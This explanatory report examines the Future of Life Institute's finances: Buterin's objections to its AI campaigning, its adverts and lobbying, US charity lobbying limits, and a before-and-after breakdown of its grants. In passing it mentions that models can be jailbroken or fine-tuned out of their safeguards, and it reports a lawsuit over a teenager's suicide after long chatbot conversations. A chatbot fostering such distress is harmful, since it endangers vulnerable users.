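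Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* reproduces Buterin's example, which is about biosafety. He describes FLI's main approach as putting guards into AI models and the machines that make biological material, so that they refuse to create anything dangerous. He calls this fragile because people can jailbreak a model (talk it into ignoring its rules) or fine-tune it (train it further until the rules no longer hold). Once the guards fail, he fears, governments will turn to harsher measures. They might ban open-source AI and then help "one good-guy AI company to establish global dominance", which would make the rest of the world an enemy.

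He also thinks regulation usually misses some of the most dangerous actors, because governments tend to exempt their own national security agencies. He regards those agencies as a frequent source of the risk, and he cited leaks from government laboratories.

Buterin's doubts about guards in AI models are well founded, and FLI itself is funding research on better safeguards for open-weight models. Guards on DNA synthesis machines are harder to dismiss, because someone who gets past a chatbot's guards and obtains a recipe still has to get the DNA made.

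The point about exemptions fits too. The EU's AI Act, which FLI claims to have helped shape, exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the licences that Aguirre proposed in September 2026 are for companies. But FLI has also campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers urged states to start negotiating a treaty on them.

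Buterin's fear of a single dominant company applies less clearly to FLI. Tegmark attacked a similar idea in *The Hopium Wars*, and FLI discourages its fellows from working for the leading laboratories. The criticism makes more sense as a warning about what could happen after a successful campaign. A government that FLI has persuaded to fear AI could still choose Amodei's remedy over Tegmark's and trust a few favoured companies.

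### The campaigns

*Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes two 60-second adverts from FLI's campaign of that name. In one, the narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and adds that machines cannot raise children. The other includes the line "our hands built America" and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The lines Combs quotes do not mention AGI or extinction. The campaign's endorsers include Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

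The adverts target voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report on TAG24. FLI said these states already feel AI's economic impact. All five had a Senate race in 2026, four without an incumbent, so candidates there had good reason to notice voters' concerns.

FLI had already increased its publicity spending before this campaign. According to its accounts, it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024 and more than its entire payroll of $5.0 million. Most of the $8 million will probably appear in the 2026 accounts.

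Measured by spending, though, "primary method" overstates the role of campaigning. FLI gave away $26.7 million in 2025, more than four times what it spent on marketing, although some of those grants pay other people to campaign. FLI also campaigned before it had any of Buterin's money, pressing a city council over nuclear weapons and making a film about killer drones. The scale and the concentration on AI are new. Nuclear war and public reasoning, both on the 2021 roadmap, did receive millions of dollars, but biosafety seems to have received very little.

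The Future of Life Institute (FLI) labels three of the four recent projects on its home page "Communications", including the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March 2026. The declaration came out of a January meeting of about 90 political, union and religious leaders at a New Orleans hotel, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises a report by The Verge. The guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. FLI deliberately left out the technology industry, whose executives had attended the Asilomar conference in 2017.

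The declaration has 33 principles by FLI's count and 34 by AFP's. They include a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists the Economic Security Project, which has an FLI grant. In its petition for the text, also titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign group Ekō says the organisers asked it to help make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history".

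Buterin liked the declaration. He wrote that it "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians, America, Europe and China", though AFP names no Chinese endorser. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. His praise makes his objection harder to pin down, because a declaration backed by a mass petition is also political action. He seems to object much less to coalition-building than to heavy spending to get new laws passed.

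FLI is working directly with Florida's state government on two projects about chatbots and AI companions, announced in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life* (Hardin, 2026). One is a course that teaches crisis counsellors to recognise when a chatbot has contributed to someone's distress. The other is a public form on which anyone can report harm from an AI product, and the state will use the reports to prepare new laws. FLI calls this the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation. Neither project restricts what companies may build, so it is difficult to see them as authoritarian.

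### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

FLI's direct lobbying is small. It hired the law firm Dentons to lobby Congress, and the lobbying disclosures total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress Wiki. FLI was already lobbying before the pause letter. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists bills from 2021 and 2022, mostly on public spending and science, including the one that became the CHIPS and Science Act.

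As part of its work in Brussels, FLI runs a widely used website on the AI Act. The site's *About us* page, written before the Act became law, says that FLI "works closely with leading AI developers" on its policy positions, which it could hardly say now. FLI also funds others active in Brussels. In 2023 it gave €365,000 to The Future Society, about 18% of that group's budget, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. The two grants to the group in Kindora's list total only $155,000, so the rest probably came through the donor-advised fund or went to a European branch.

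FLI's lobbying spending in Brussels is unknown because in 2021 the EU stopped requiring non-commercial organisations to declare a lobbying budget. In Germany, FLI reported spending nothing on lobbying in 2025, though it named three people who lobby for it, including Tegmark. Its one specific aim there was a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

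### What US law lets a charity spend

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so gifts to it are tax-deductible. In return, it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may lobby, but lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what it does. Because that phrase is vague, the law lets most public charities choose a fixed limit instead, based on their annual charitable spending.

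| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Share the charity may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total reaches $1 million |

Under the fixed limit, a charity that spends $17 million or more a year can spend up to $1 million of it on lobbying. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, so if it has chosen the fixed limit, it could have spent $1 million on lobbying that year, including at most $250,000 on urging the public to lobby. A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it overspends by a wide margin for several years.

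These limits matter less than they seem to, because the legal definition of lobbying is narrow. Direct lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation to lawmakers or their staff. An appeal to the public counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a side and asks people to act. "Regulate AI" does not refer to any bill. If the adverts had asked viewers to tell their senators to vote for a particular bill, the $8 million would have been 32 times the yearly limit on such appeals. A grant for another charity's general costs does not normally count as lobbying either, even if that charity lobbies.

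An organisation that wants to go further usually sets up a second body under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit and can support candidates as long as that is not its main activity. Gifts to this body are not tax-deductible, and it does not have to publish its donors' names. A super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of the candidates, must publish its donors' names, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public may learn only that group's name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises one AI safety group for this, arguing that people who demand openness from AI companies should accept it themselves.

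Future of Life Action and Research may be a 501(c)(4) group, since "Action" is common in the names of such groups. FLI lists it in its accounts as a non-profit with Aguirre on its board, but does not explain what it does or its tax status. The group owed FLI $2,883 in shared costs at the end of 2025, so it had probably done very little by then.

### FLI's reasons for campaigning

FLI did not immediately answer when CoinDesk asked about Buterin's post. In the post, Buterin had included FLI's argument that AGI is advancing fast and somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

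Aguirre defended the campaigning that month without mentioning Buterin. He called the Florida partnership "prohuman policy in action" and said an overwhelming majority of Americans want guardrails on AI. This partly answers the charge of authoritarianism, since FLI would be pressing for something voters already favour. But FLI's evidence in the same announcement was that 77% support a rule against companies exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI, which is much easier to agree to than a ceiling on computing power.

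The claim about company money is easier to check.

| Who | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, Protect What's Human | $8 million | advertising, 2026 |
| FLI, lobbying through Dentons | about $450,000 | all filings to March 2026 |
| Public First Action | more than $80 million | money raised to June 2026 |
| Digital industry, EU lobbying | €151 million | 2025 |

The last figure is from Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* and covers the whole industry, which has many concerns besides AI. In American elections, the industry works mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and people from OpenAI. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. One of its main opponents is Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) that wants safeguards on AI. Anthropic gave Public First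 Action $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

FLI's "big money pool" therefore looks small beside those of the other spenders in this contest. But Public First Action has already raised ten times the cost of FLI's adverts, which weakens the argument that FLI must step in because nobody else will. FLI could reply that a group with Anthropic's money is unlikely to demand a ban on superintelligence, since the ban would apply to Anthropic too.

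The same contest partly supports Buterin's point about backlash. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June, which its organisers attributed to anger at super PACs that had spent against pro-regulation candidates. So political spending did provoke a reaction, though here the industry's spending helped those who want to regulate it.

### The alternative he prefers

Buterin's own approach is called d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration". He explained the thinking behind it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), arguing that some technologies reduce the harm that others do, and that the world builds too few of them because profit alone does not reward building them. Tallinn, one of FLI's directors, was among those he thanked for comments.

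In his 2026 post, Buterin named air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure hardware, with open designs that anyone can use. An air filter catches a virus whether it came from an attack, a laboratory accident or an animal, and officials don't have to decide who may own one. He had recently committed about $40 million, slightly less than FLI received from the Lightcone Foundation in 2025. CryptoPotato describes the commitment as money for secure hardware and for systems that improve privacy and cybersecurity, while MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that only a large part of it was for secure hardware.

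d/acc works better against attacks by people than against the danger FLI cares about most. If an AI system were much better than any human at finding flaws, defenders would have to fix their software faster than the system could break in. Better hardware would help, but d/acc would not stop a company from building such a system.

Buterin has not ruled out limits altogether. In a January 2025 blog post, he discussed temporarily cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more, with controls built into the chips, as a possible emergency measure to buy time. FLI has helped fund work on similar controls. Buterin and FLI might well want the same controls but disagree about who should have to use them and when.

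Buterin returned to the subject at the end of 2026. In a scenario he called Plan C, laboratories that care about safety would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports his objection that this could spread mistrust among the laboratories. He prefers stronger defences everywhere and wider access to open-weight AI. Tegmark would agree with the criticism of Plan C but would be much less happy about giving people access to more powerful models.

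### What a donor can expect

The law gives Buterin almost no say over the money. If a charity spends an unrestricted gift outside its stated purposes, a state attorney general can normally sue, but a donor can do so only in some circumstances. FLI is a Pennsylvania non-profit with its office in California, so officials in either state could get involved.

The notes to FLI's accounts list its purposes as supporting "research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and developing optimistic visions of the future. These purposes are broad enough to include an advertising campaign about AI. But the notes also describe FLI as a funder of research teams and do not mention campaigning, so anyone who relied on that description might be as surprised as Buterin was.

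Buterin could have attached written terms, such as a requirement that half the proceeds go to biosafety. A charity can also bind itself by raising money for one purpose, but a roadmap covering "all major existential risks", along with peace and public reasoning, is probably too general to have that effect. Lightcone's 2025 gift to FLI was unrestricted too, according to the German register.

Buterin's moral claim is stronger than his legal one. FLI showed him a plan, and he gave partly because of it. A donor who expects to give a small charity at most $25 million also has less reason to think carefully about terms than one who knows he is giving half a billion. But AI has changed a lot in five years. ChatGPT did not exist when FLI wrote the roadmap, and few donors would want a charity to keep to a plan that its directors thought was out of date.

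Buterin could fairly expect FLI to tell him about the change, listen to his objections, and avoid implying that he agreed. He was able to raise his objections several times, though FLI did not change course. FLI states that he has no role in its decisions, but its main fellowships still carry his name, and winners must acknowledge FLI's view of the leading AI companies. People could easily think that view is his. Renaming the fellowships would take FLI almost no money or effort.

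### Critics from other sides

Unlike FLI's critics in the industry, Buterin thinks AI is dangerous. AFP reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House call FLI's work "doomerism" that will slow innovation and let China pull ahead. A ban on superintelligence would slow AI developers, while labels on AI content and a reporting form in Florida would hardly do so. On the ban, FLI's answer to the concern about China depends on whether China would accept the same limit.

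OpenAI has been suspicious of who funds its critics. In 2025, while Musk was suing the company, it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, which FLI funds. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind them, and the critics called this intimidation. Musk paid for FLI's first grants, but almost all of its money now comes from Buterin's tokens, by way of Lightcone.

The philosopher Émile Torres criticises FLI from the opposite direction. Torres and Timnit Gebru argue that the people who build AGI and many of those who warn about it share one set of beliefs, in which the highest goal is a future of superior, post-human beings. On this view, talk of extinction serves to protect that future. FLI's founders have written enthusiastically about the far future, but a declaration that puts humans in charge, and that a teachers' union and an actors' union have signed,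 is an unlikely way to promote replacing humans. Torres could still ask whether FLI's leaders object to post-human beings as such, or only to those that arrive before anyone can control them. The adverts about first dates and human hands do not address that question.

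## Did the anti-race stance decide who received money?

FLI's opposition to an AGI race explains the subjects it has funded since 2024 much better than it explains which applicants won grants. Most of the programmes it opened after the pause letter were about racing or agreements between countries. But FLI funded people who disagreed with it in its research programmes, and several of its larger grants have little to do with a race. It seems to have looked for grantees who shared its views only when it paid for campaigning.

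The stance's effect on who received money can only be tested roughly. ChatGPT appeared four months before the pause letter, and over the next two years FLI also hired many of its staff and began to rely on payments from Lightcone. The letter was partly a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the stance did not necessarily cause the changes that followed the letter.

### Sorting the grants

The table below compares FLI's known grants from January 2021 up to the pause letter with those it has made since. It follows these rules:

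- Only grants to outside people and organisations count. This leaves out Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, payments into the donor-advised fund with no final recipient, and Improve the News, whose tie to FLI's directors is unsettled.
- A grant belongs to the period in which applications closed, whenever FLI paid it. The nuclear war projects therefore come before the letter. So do the fellows in the class of 2023, who most likely applied in the autumn of 2022.
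- The type depends on the project and not on the recipient. When a security institute writes teaching material for churches, the grant counts as religious.
- Amounts cover the whole award. A PhD fellow counts as $360,000, which assumes $30,000 a year in tuition, and a postdoctoral fellow as $250,000. Each religious project counts as $125,000, the middle of the range FLI expected.
- If only the total for a call or a joint payment is public, the grantees whose amounts are unknown share the remainder equally. Five institutional grants with no known amount add to the number of grants but not to the dollars.

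| Type of work | Grants before | Dollars before | Grants after | Dollars after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 13 | $4.5 million | 9 | $2.6 million |
| Nuclear and biological risk | 10 | $3.0 million | 0 | $0 |
| AI governance, law and economics | 2 | $0.6 million | 21 | $6.9 million |
| International cooperation | 0 | $0 | 14 | $3.1 million |
| Civic and religious groups | 0 | $0 | 19 | $5.9 million |
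| Media | 0 | $0 | 5 | $1.5 million |
| Security policy | 0 | $0 | 2 | $1.7 million |
| Biodiversity and hopeful futures | 2 | $2.1 million | 3 | $0.4 million |
| Subject unclear | 2 | $1.1 million | 5 | $0.8 million |
| **Total** | **29** | **$11.3 million** | **78** | **$22.9 million** |

The figures for the earlier period are less complete. They leave out the $180.9 million that FLI granted in 2022 to recipients it has not named, which is sixteen times the column's total. FLI's list for 2023 gives 16 organisations but no months, so the table includes only the AI Objectives Institute, whose grant FLI posted that October. The figures for the later period leave out FLI's payments to video makers, its share of the funding round on chip hardware, and perhaps half of what it granted in 2025.

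Some entries are also guesses. The Future of Life Institute announced 13 awards on power concentration but describes only nine projects, including a review of the laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance, so the other four are under "subject unclear". The Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) lists $350,000 for that group but doesn't describe its project. The project is probably the index of how far AI helps to concentrate power, so it counts as governance.

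The comparison depends on which grants are included and how they are dated. Improve the News received $6.2 million from FLI in 2021 and 2022, and including it would make media the largest type of grant before the letter, with over a third of the money. Dating the nuclear projects by when FLI paid for them would move most of them to the later period, where they would make up about 12% of the total.

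The 107 grants also come from far fewer decisions, so it is useful to look at the programmes as well. Twelve of the 19 civic and religious grants, for example, came from a single call. FLI opened two programmes between 2021 and the letter (the technical fellowships and the nuclear war research) and six afterwards, counting the US-China fellowships.

### What the stance would predict

If the stance shaped FLI's grantmaking, grants about restraining AGI should start to appear after the March 2023 letter, and they do. No known grant had this subject before the letter, and 18 have since: the six designs for global institutions, the five US-China fellows, the three religious projects, PauseAI US, and the projects on a moratorium, on talks between the United States, China and the EU, and on the risks of superhuman AI. They total about $3.5 million, or 15% of the money in the later period. This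 share overlaps with the one estimated earlier for international work, but it includes campaigners and counts whole awards instead of yearly payments.

The programmes show a stronger pattern. FLI opened six after the letter and cited a race to justify three of them, on AI for development, public engagement and religion. Two others, the institutional designs and the US-China fellowships, were about agreements between countries. The sixth, a call on power concentration, was about something else, though FLI also worried there about AI that no human controls. FLI did not mention a race to AGI in its two earlier programmes.

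The stance also gives FLI a reason to spend less on technical safety, because research that improves control could make an agreement harder to keep, as the two-country game showed. FLI's spending on technical safety did fall, from $4.5 million to $2.6 million. But FLI awarded nine fellowships in 2022 and four in 2023, so most of the drop was in funding for people who had probably applied before the letter. The stance probably did not cause the fall, though it may have kept the programme small.

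Four cases show that stopping the race has not been FLI's only criterion for grants. If it were, FLI would drop subjects unrelated to AI and avoid organisations that treat AI mainly as a matter of national power.

### The Federation of American Scientists

Scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. In September 2024 it announced $1.5 million from FLI for an 18-month study of AI and global risk. FLI's tax data for 2024 list only $750,000, but FLI's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) gives the full amount, so FLI most likely paid the other half in 2025. The $1.5 million grant is one of the largest FLI has made to an outside group.

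The Federation of American Scientists planned to cover nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security through workshops with experts and officials, short policy projects, fellowships, research and a summit in Washington in 2026. Its announcement does not mention AGI or a race. Tegmark came closest when he wrote that the power of AI systems "continues to grow unchecked" and that the risk of misuse and accidents was growing with it.

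The project ended on 20 May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where the Federation presented its main report, *Converging Risks*. The report breaks each risk down into a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence, and looks at how AI changes all three. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists six papers beside it. One is about AGI, and the other five cover nuclear risks, nuclear command systems, biology, cyber security and the armed forces. Jedidah Isler, the Federation's chief scientist, said that policy could not come from "a state of hype, fear or ignorance" and that the government should begin by building its own capacity to deal with AI.

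FLI could not have been hoping for a call to pause AI from this. The Federation also gave out awards that evening, one of them to Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by the leading AI companies. FLI tells its fellows that working for several of those companies is a net negative for humanity, yet it was a partner in the event. Awards also went to Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Sneha Revanur, whose respective organisations, HITRECORD and Encode, both have FLI grants. The policy awards went to two senators who want AI companies regulated, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

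FLI's older interests explain the grant more simply than its stance against an AGI race does. FLI campaigned against nuclear weapons and killer robots for years before it campaigned against AGI, and five of the six papers would have made sense to its directors in 2017. The grant could still be connected to the stance. Tegmark argued in 2024 that racing China to AGI would harm American security, and the group could only win that argument if security experts took AI seriously as a danger.

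### The Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology is a think tank that works on the security risks of new technologies. Its $242,981 grant pays for the guidance on national security in antitrust cases, which is for agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the Defense Department. The grant is about 6% of the most FLI planned to spend on power concentration.

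This research could help or hurt FLI's cause. The claim that breaking up a large AI company would help China is a version of the argument for racing, and a clear test might show that the claim is rarely true. But the test might also show that security sometimes justifies leaving a very large AI company intact, which would support the concentration of power FLI was trying to prevent. FLI chose the question but left the conclusion to the researchers.

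The institute's other work also covers both sides of the dispute. Some of its specialists think talks with China about loss of control over AI are possible, and it has worked on American export controls. A funder choosing grantees for their opposition to an AGI race would probably have picked a group with a clearer position.

### Technical fellowships and Wise Ancestors

FLI kept funding technical safety after 2023, even though its stance gave it a reason to stop. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* advertised the Buterin PhD fellowship on the same terms as in 2021, with a deadline in November 2025. Some of this funding was already committed, since a student who started in 2022 can expect money until 2027 whatever FLI now thinks. But FLI also chose six new fellows after the letter, and in 2024 it gave $365,000 to support the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

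FLI seems to have settled the tension by having fellows make a promise about pay from labs in the AGI race. The anti-race stance shaped this rule more than any other in FLI's grantmaking. The rule applies to fellows' next jobs and does not restrict their research.

The biodiversity project Wise Ancestors is the clearest exception, because opposing an AGI race gives no reason to fund it. FLI paid $1.1 million to launch it in 2022, and Grantable lists another $169,000 for it in 2024, after the pause letter, when FLI was already known mainly for its AI work. Kindora lists the purpose as conservation "for the benefit of all".

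In June 2024, FLI still listed biodiversity among the subjects it worked on, along with advanced AI, military AI, nuclear war, biological risk and "new pro-social platforms". Aguirre has sat on the board of Wise Ancestors, and the grants for it went to Scotts Valley, California, near Santa Cruz, where he is a professor. A director's personal interest probably explains these grants better than any policy does. The second payment was much smaller than the first, which fits a shift towards AI, though a launch usually costs more than later support.

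### Other explanations

ChatGPT helps to explain why there were civic groups for FLI to fund from 2024 on, but not why FLI wanted to fund them. Before chatbots became popular, voice actors and parents had little reason to organise around AI, and trade unions were mostly worried about other kinds of automation. But a funder alarmed by ChatGPT could just as well have paid for more technical research, and FLI already had a fellowship programme it could have expanded.

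The people running FLI's programmes changed at about the same time as its grantmaking. FLI had four employees in 2021 and more than 35 full-time staff by May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The tax returns on ProPublica name only the best-paid people. Besides the directors, they list one person in 2021, who worked on policy. A director of communications and outreach first appears in 2022, and Emilia Javorsky, director of the Futures Program, in 2023. The Futures Program then ran the calls on development, global institutions and power concentration, and the Outreach Program ran the one on public engagement. New teams tend to design programmes that suit their skills, so some of the change would probably have happened without the stance. But the directors who hired these teams also published the pause letter.

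*The size of the gift.* Buterin's money made all of this affordable. FLI could not have offered $5 million in one call on its pre-2021 income. But a bigger budget doesn't fully explain the changes, because grants for technical safety, nuclear research and biodiversity all shrank. It doesn't explain their timing either, since FLI was richest at the end of 2021, when its open programmes paid only for academic research, and it began funding civic groups after most of the money had gone to other organisations.

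The founders' older interests explain a lot of the grantmaking. FLI was a campaigning organisation as well as a research funder long before 2021, and in 2015 it was already paying for work on the economics of AI. When Tegmark announced the $25 million programme in 2021, well before ChatGPT, the notes to FLI's podcast described it as a programme of "AI Existential Safety Grants". He also said on the podcast that an early grant had changed his career, which may be one reason the fellowships have lasted. The interest in media is old too, if Improve the News counts. The older interests don't explain the moratorium, the US-China fellows or PauseAI US, since FLI had not paid for anything like them before.

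FLI can only fund people who apply or whom it already knows. It said the first goal of its power concentration call was "to understand who is working on this problem", so the winners partly reflect who applied. The two small calls of 2024 suggest that FLI also cared about the subject. More than 100 people competed for the ten grants on development and at most about 30 for the six on global institutions, so applicants to the institutions call were at least twice as likely to win. Development received $150,000 of the $240,000, or 63%, but would have received more than three-quarters if FLI had divided the money in proportion to the number of applicants.

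The stance could have mattered alongside any of these factors, and several of them had their effect through it. FLI's leaders were worried about AI before ChatGPT, ChatGPT made the worry urgent and gave them an audience, and the gift paid for people to act on it. The stance's own contribution is easiest to see in two subjects that the other factors would not account for, limits on AGI and relations between the United States and China.

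### Did applicants have to agree with FLI?

A funder can use its beliefs to choose subjects or to choose people. A cancer charity pays only for work on cancer but does not ask its scientists to agree on the cause, while a political party usually expects the people it pays to share its aims. If FLI worked like the charity, its grantees within any one subject would hold different views about racing to build AGI, whereas they would mostly agree if it worked like the party.

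| Programme | What FLI asked applicants to accept | Winners known to differ from FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Global institutions | A design had to cope with no AGI, one or several | Belfield, Bullock and Tan would all let AGI development go ahead |
| Power concentration | AI is advancing fast and advanced systems need to be safe | None |
| Public engagement | AI should serve people as a tool, and FLI's position statement was the guide | None |
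| Technical fellowships | FLI's view of the leading laboratories, which winners must acknowledge, and the promise about pay | None |
| Direct grants | Peaceful and lawful conduct | The Federation honoured the head of an industry body |

The grants for designing global institutions are the best evidence that FLI did not require grantees to agree with it. FLI published Belfield's paper even though it ends with an allied project of the kind that Tegmark opposes. Outside experts had reviewed the proposals, which probably helped applicants who disagreed with FLI. But each of these grants was only $15,000, so FLI risked little by funding people who disagreed with it.

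The call on public engagement contains the rule that comes closest to a test of belief. In it, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) referred applicants to its position on AI "to assess alignment". FLI did not ask anyone to sign the pause letter or support a ban, and it offered to work with groups from across the political spectrum. Still, applicants who read FLI's position and disagreed would have had reason to doubt their chances. The 14 winners differ widely in politics and religion, but judging by their projects, all of them want more restraint on AI.

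In both this call and the one on power concentration, FLI warned that it would probably reject projects dismissive of the risks of advanced AI. A critic who thinks AGI is mostly a sales pitch, as AI Now does, would have had trouble meeting that condition. FLI was also unlikely to fund a project on power concentration that treated "democratization" as just making AI widely available. Buterin favours wider access to open-weight models, so a proposal based on his views would have needed more than a call for wider access to win FLI's money. These conditions exclude people who reject the premises of the stance, but not someone who accepts that AGI is dangerous and concludes that the United States had better build it first.

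FLI also has some influence after it has made an award, because both calls paid for only one year at a time. Many funders do this to avoid paying for failed projects, but it gives a grantee with a three-year plan a reason not to annoy FLI in the first year. There is no sign that FLI has cut off anyone over a disagreement.

No rejected applicant appears to have complained publicly that FLI turned them down for their opinions. That is weak evidence that opinions didn't affect funding, because people who live on grants seldom criticise funders by name, and FLI's reviews are confidential. No current grantee seems to have attacked the call for a ban on superintelligence either, but grantees have little to gain by doing so, and most work on narrower questions.

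In the civic grants, choosing a subject is hard to separate from choosing people. FLI cannot pay for "grassroots" pressure against uncontrolled AI without paying people who want to apply it. PauseAI US received $200,000 to spread a particular message, and a group with the opposite message would not have fitted the call. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records $550,000 for a project to steer AI towards protecting families, and a think tank that saw no threat to families would have had no such project to propose. By this measure, the stance influenced the choice of grantees for roughly a quarter of the known money since the letter.

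### Two other funders

Other AI safety funders made grants in the same years without taking FLI's public stance, so their grants help show what FLI might have funded without it. The most useful comparisons are Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and once funded FLI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is comparable to FLI in size. It announced a total of $21.29 million for its round in the second half of 2023, but that included grants through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The round itself recommended $9.16 million. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles such figures second-hand, lists $34.33 million for the fund in 2025. FLI granted $7.3 million in 2024 and $26.7 million in 2025.

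The fund's largest backer is Jaan Tallinn, who is also one of FLI's five directors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists about $2 million from Tallinn in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. The same list includes $189,000 in 2023 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that promotes American technology and would be an unlikely recipient if the funder backed only opponents of a race. Tallinn can therefore support work on an AI race without FLI, and a fund that depends heavily on him has paid for people on different sides of the question.

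The Survival and Flourishing Fund also chooses grantees differently from FLI. In 2025 it had three separate tracks of recommendations and a fourth set that combined them, and a group's total was the sum of all four, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Several people share the decision, so no single position is likely to shape the whole list. At FLI, reviewers rank proposals submitted in response to a call that FLI has written.

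Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the clearest comparison because it also funded the Institute for Security and Technology. Its grants database lists $240,597 to the institute for an initiative on export controls for AI chips, within $2,400 of what FLI paid the institute for its antitrust work. The database also lists $1,610,178 in general support for SeedAI, a Washington nonprofit that works on AI policy, and $500,000 to Speculative Technologies for training leaders.

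FLI was therefore not the only funder of security-policy bodies, and its anti-race stance is not needed to explain those grants. AI had become a security issue in Washington, which made security institutes obvious recipients. However, Coefficient's grant was for controls that restrict China's access to chips, while FLI's was for rules that might stop an American company from using China as an excuse. One pair of grants is too little to prove a pattern, and FLI has itself recommended export controls on advanced models. Until someone sorts all three funders' grants by the same rules, it is unclear whether FLI's turn towards unions, churches and protesters was unusual or an early, well-publicised case of something other funders were also doing.
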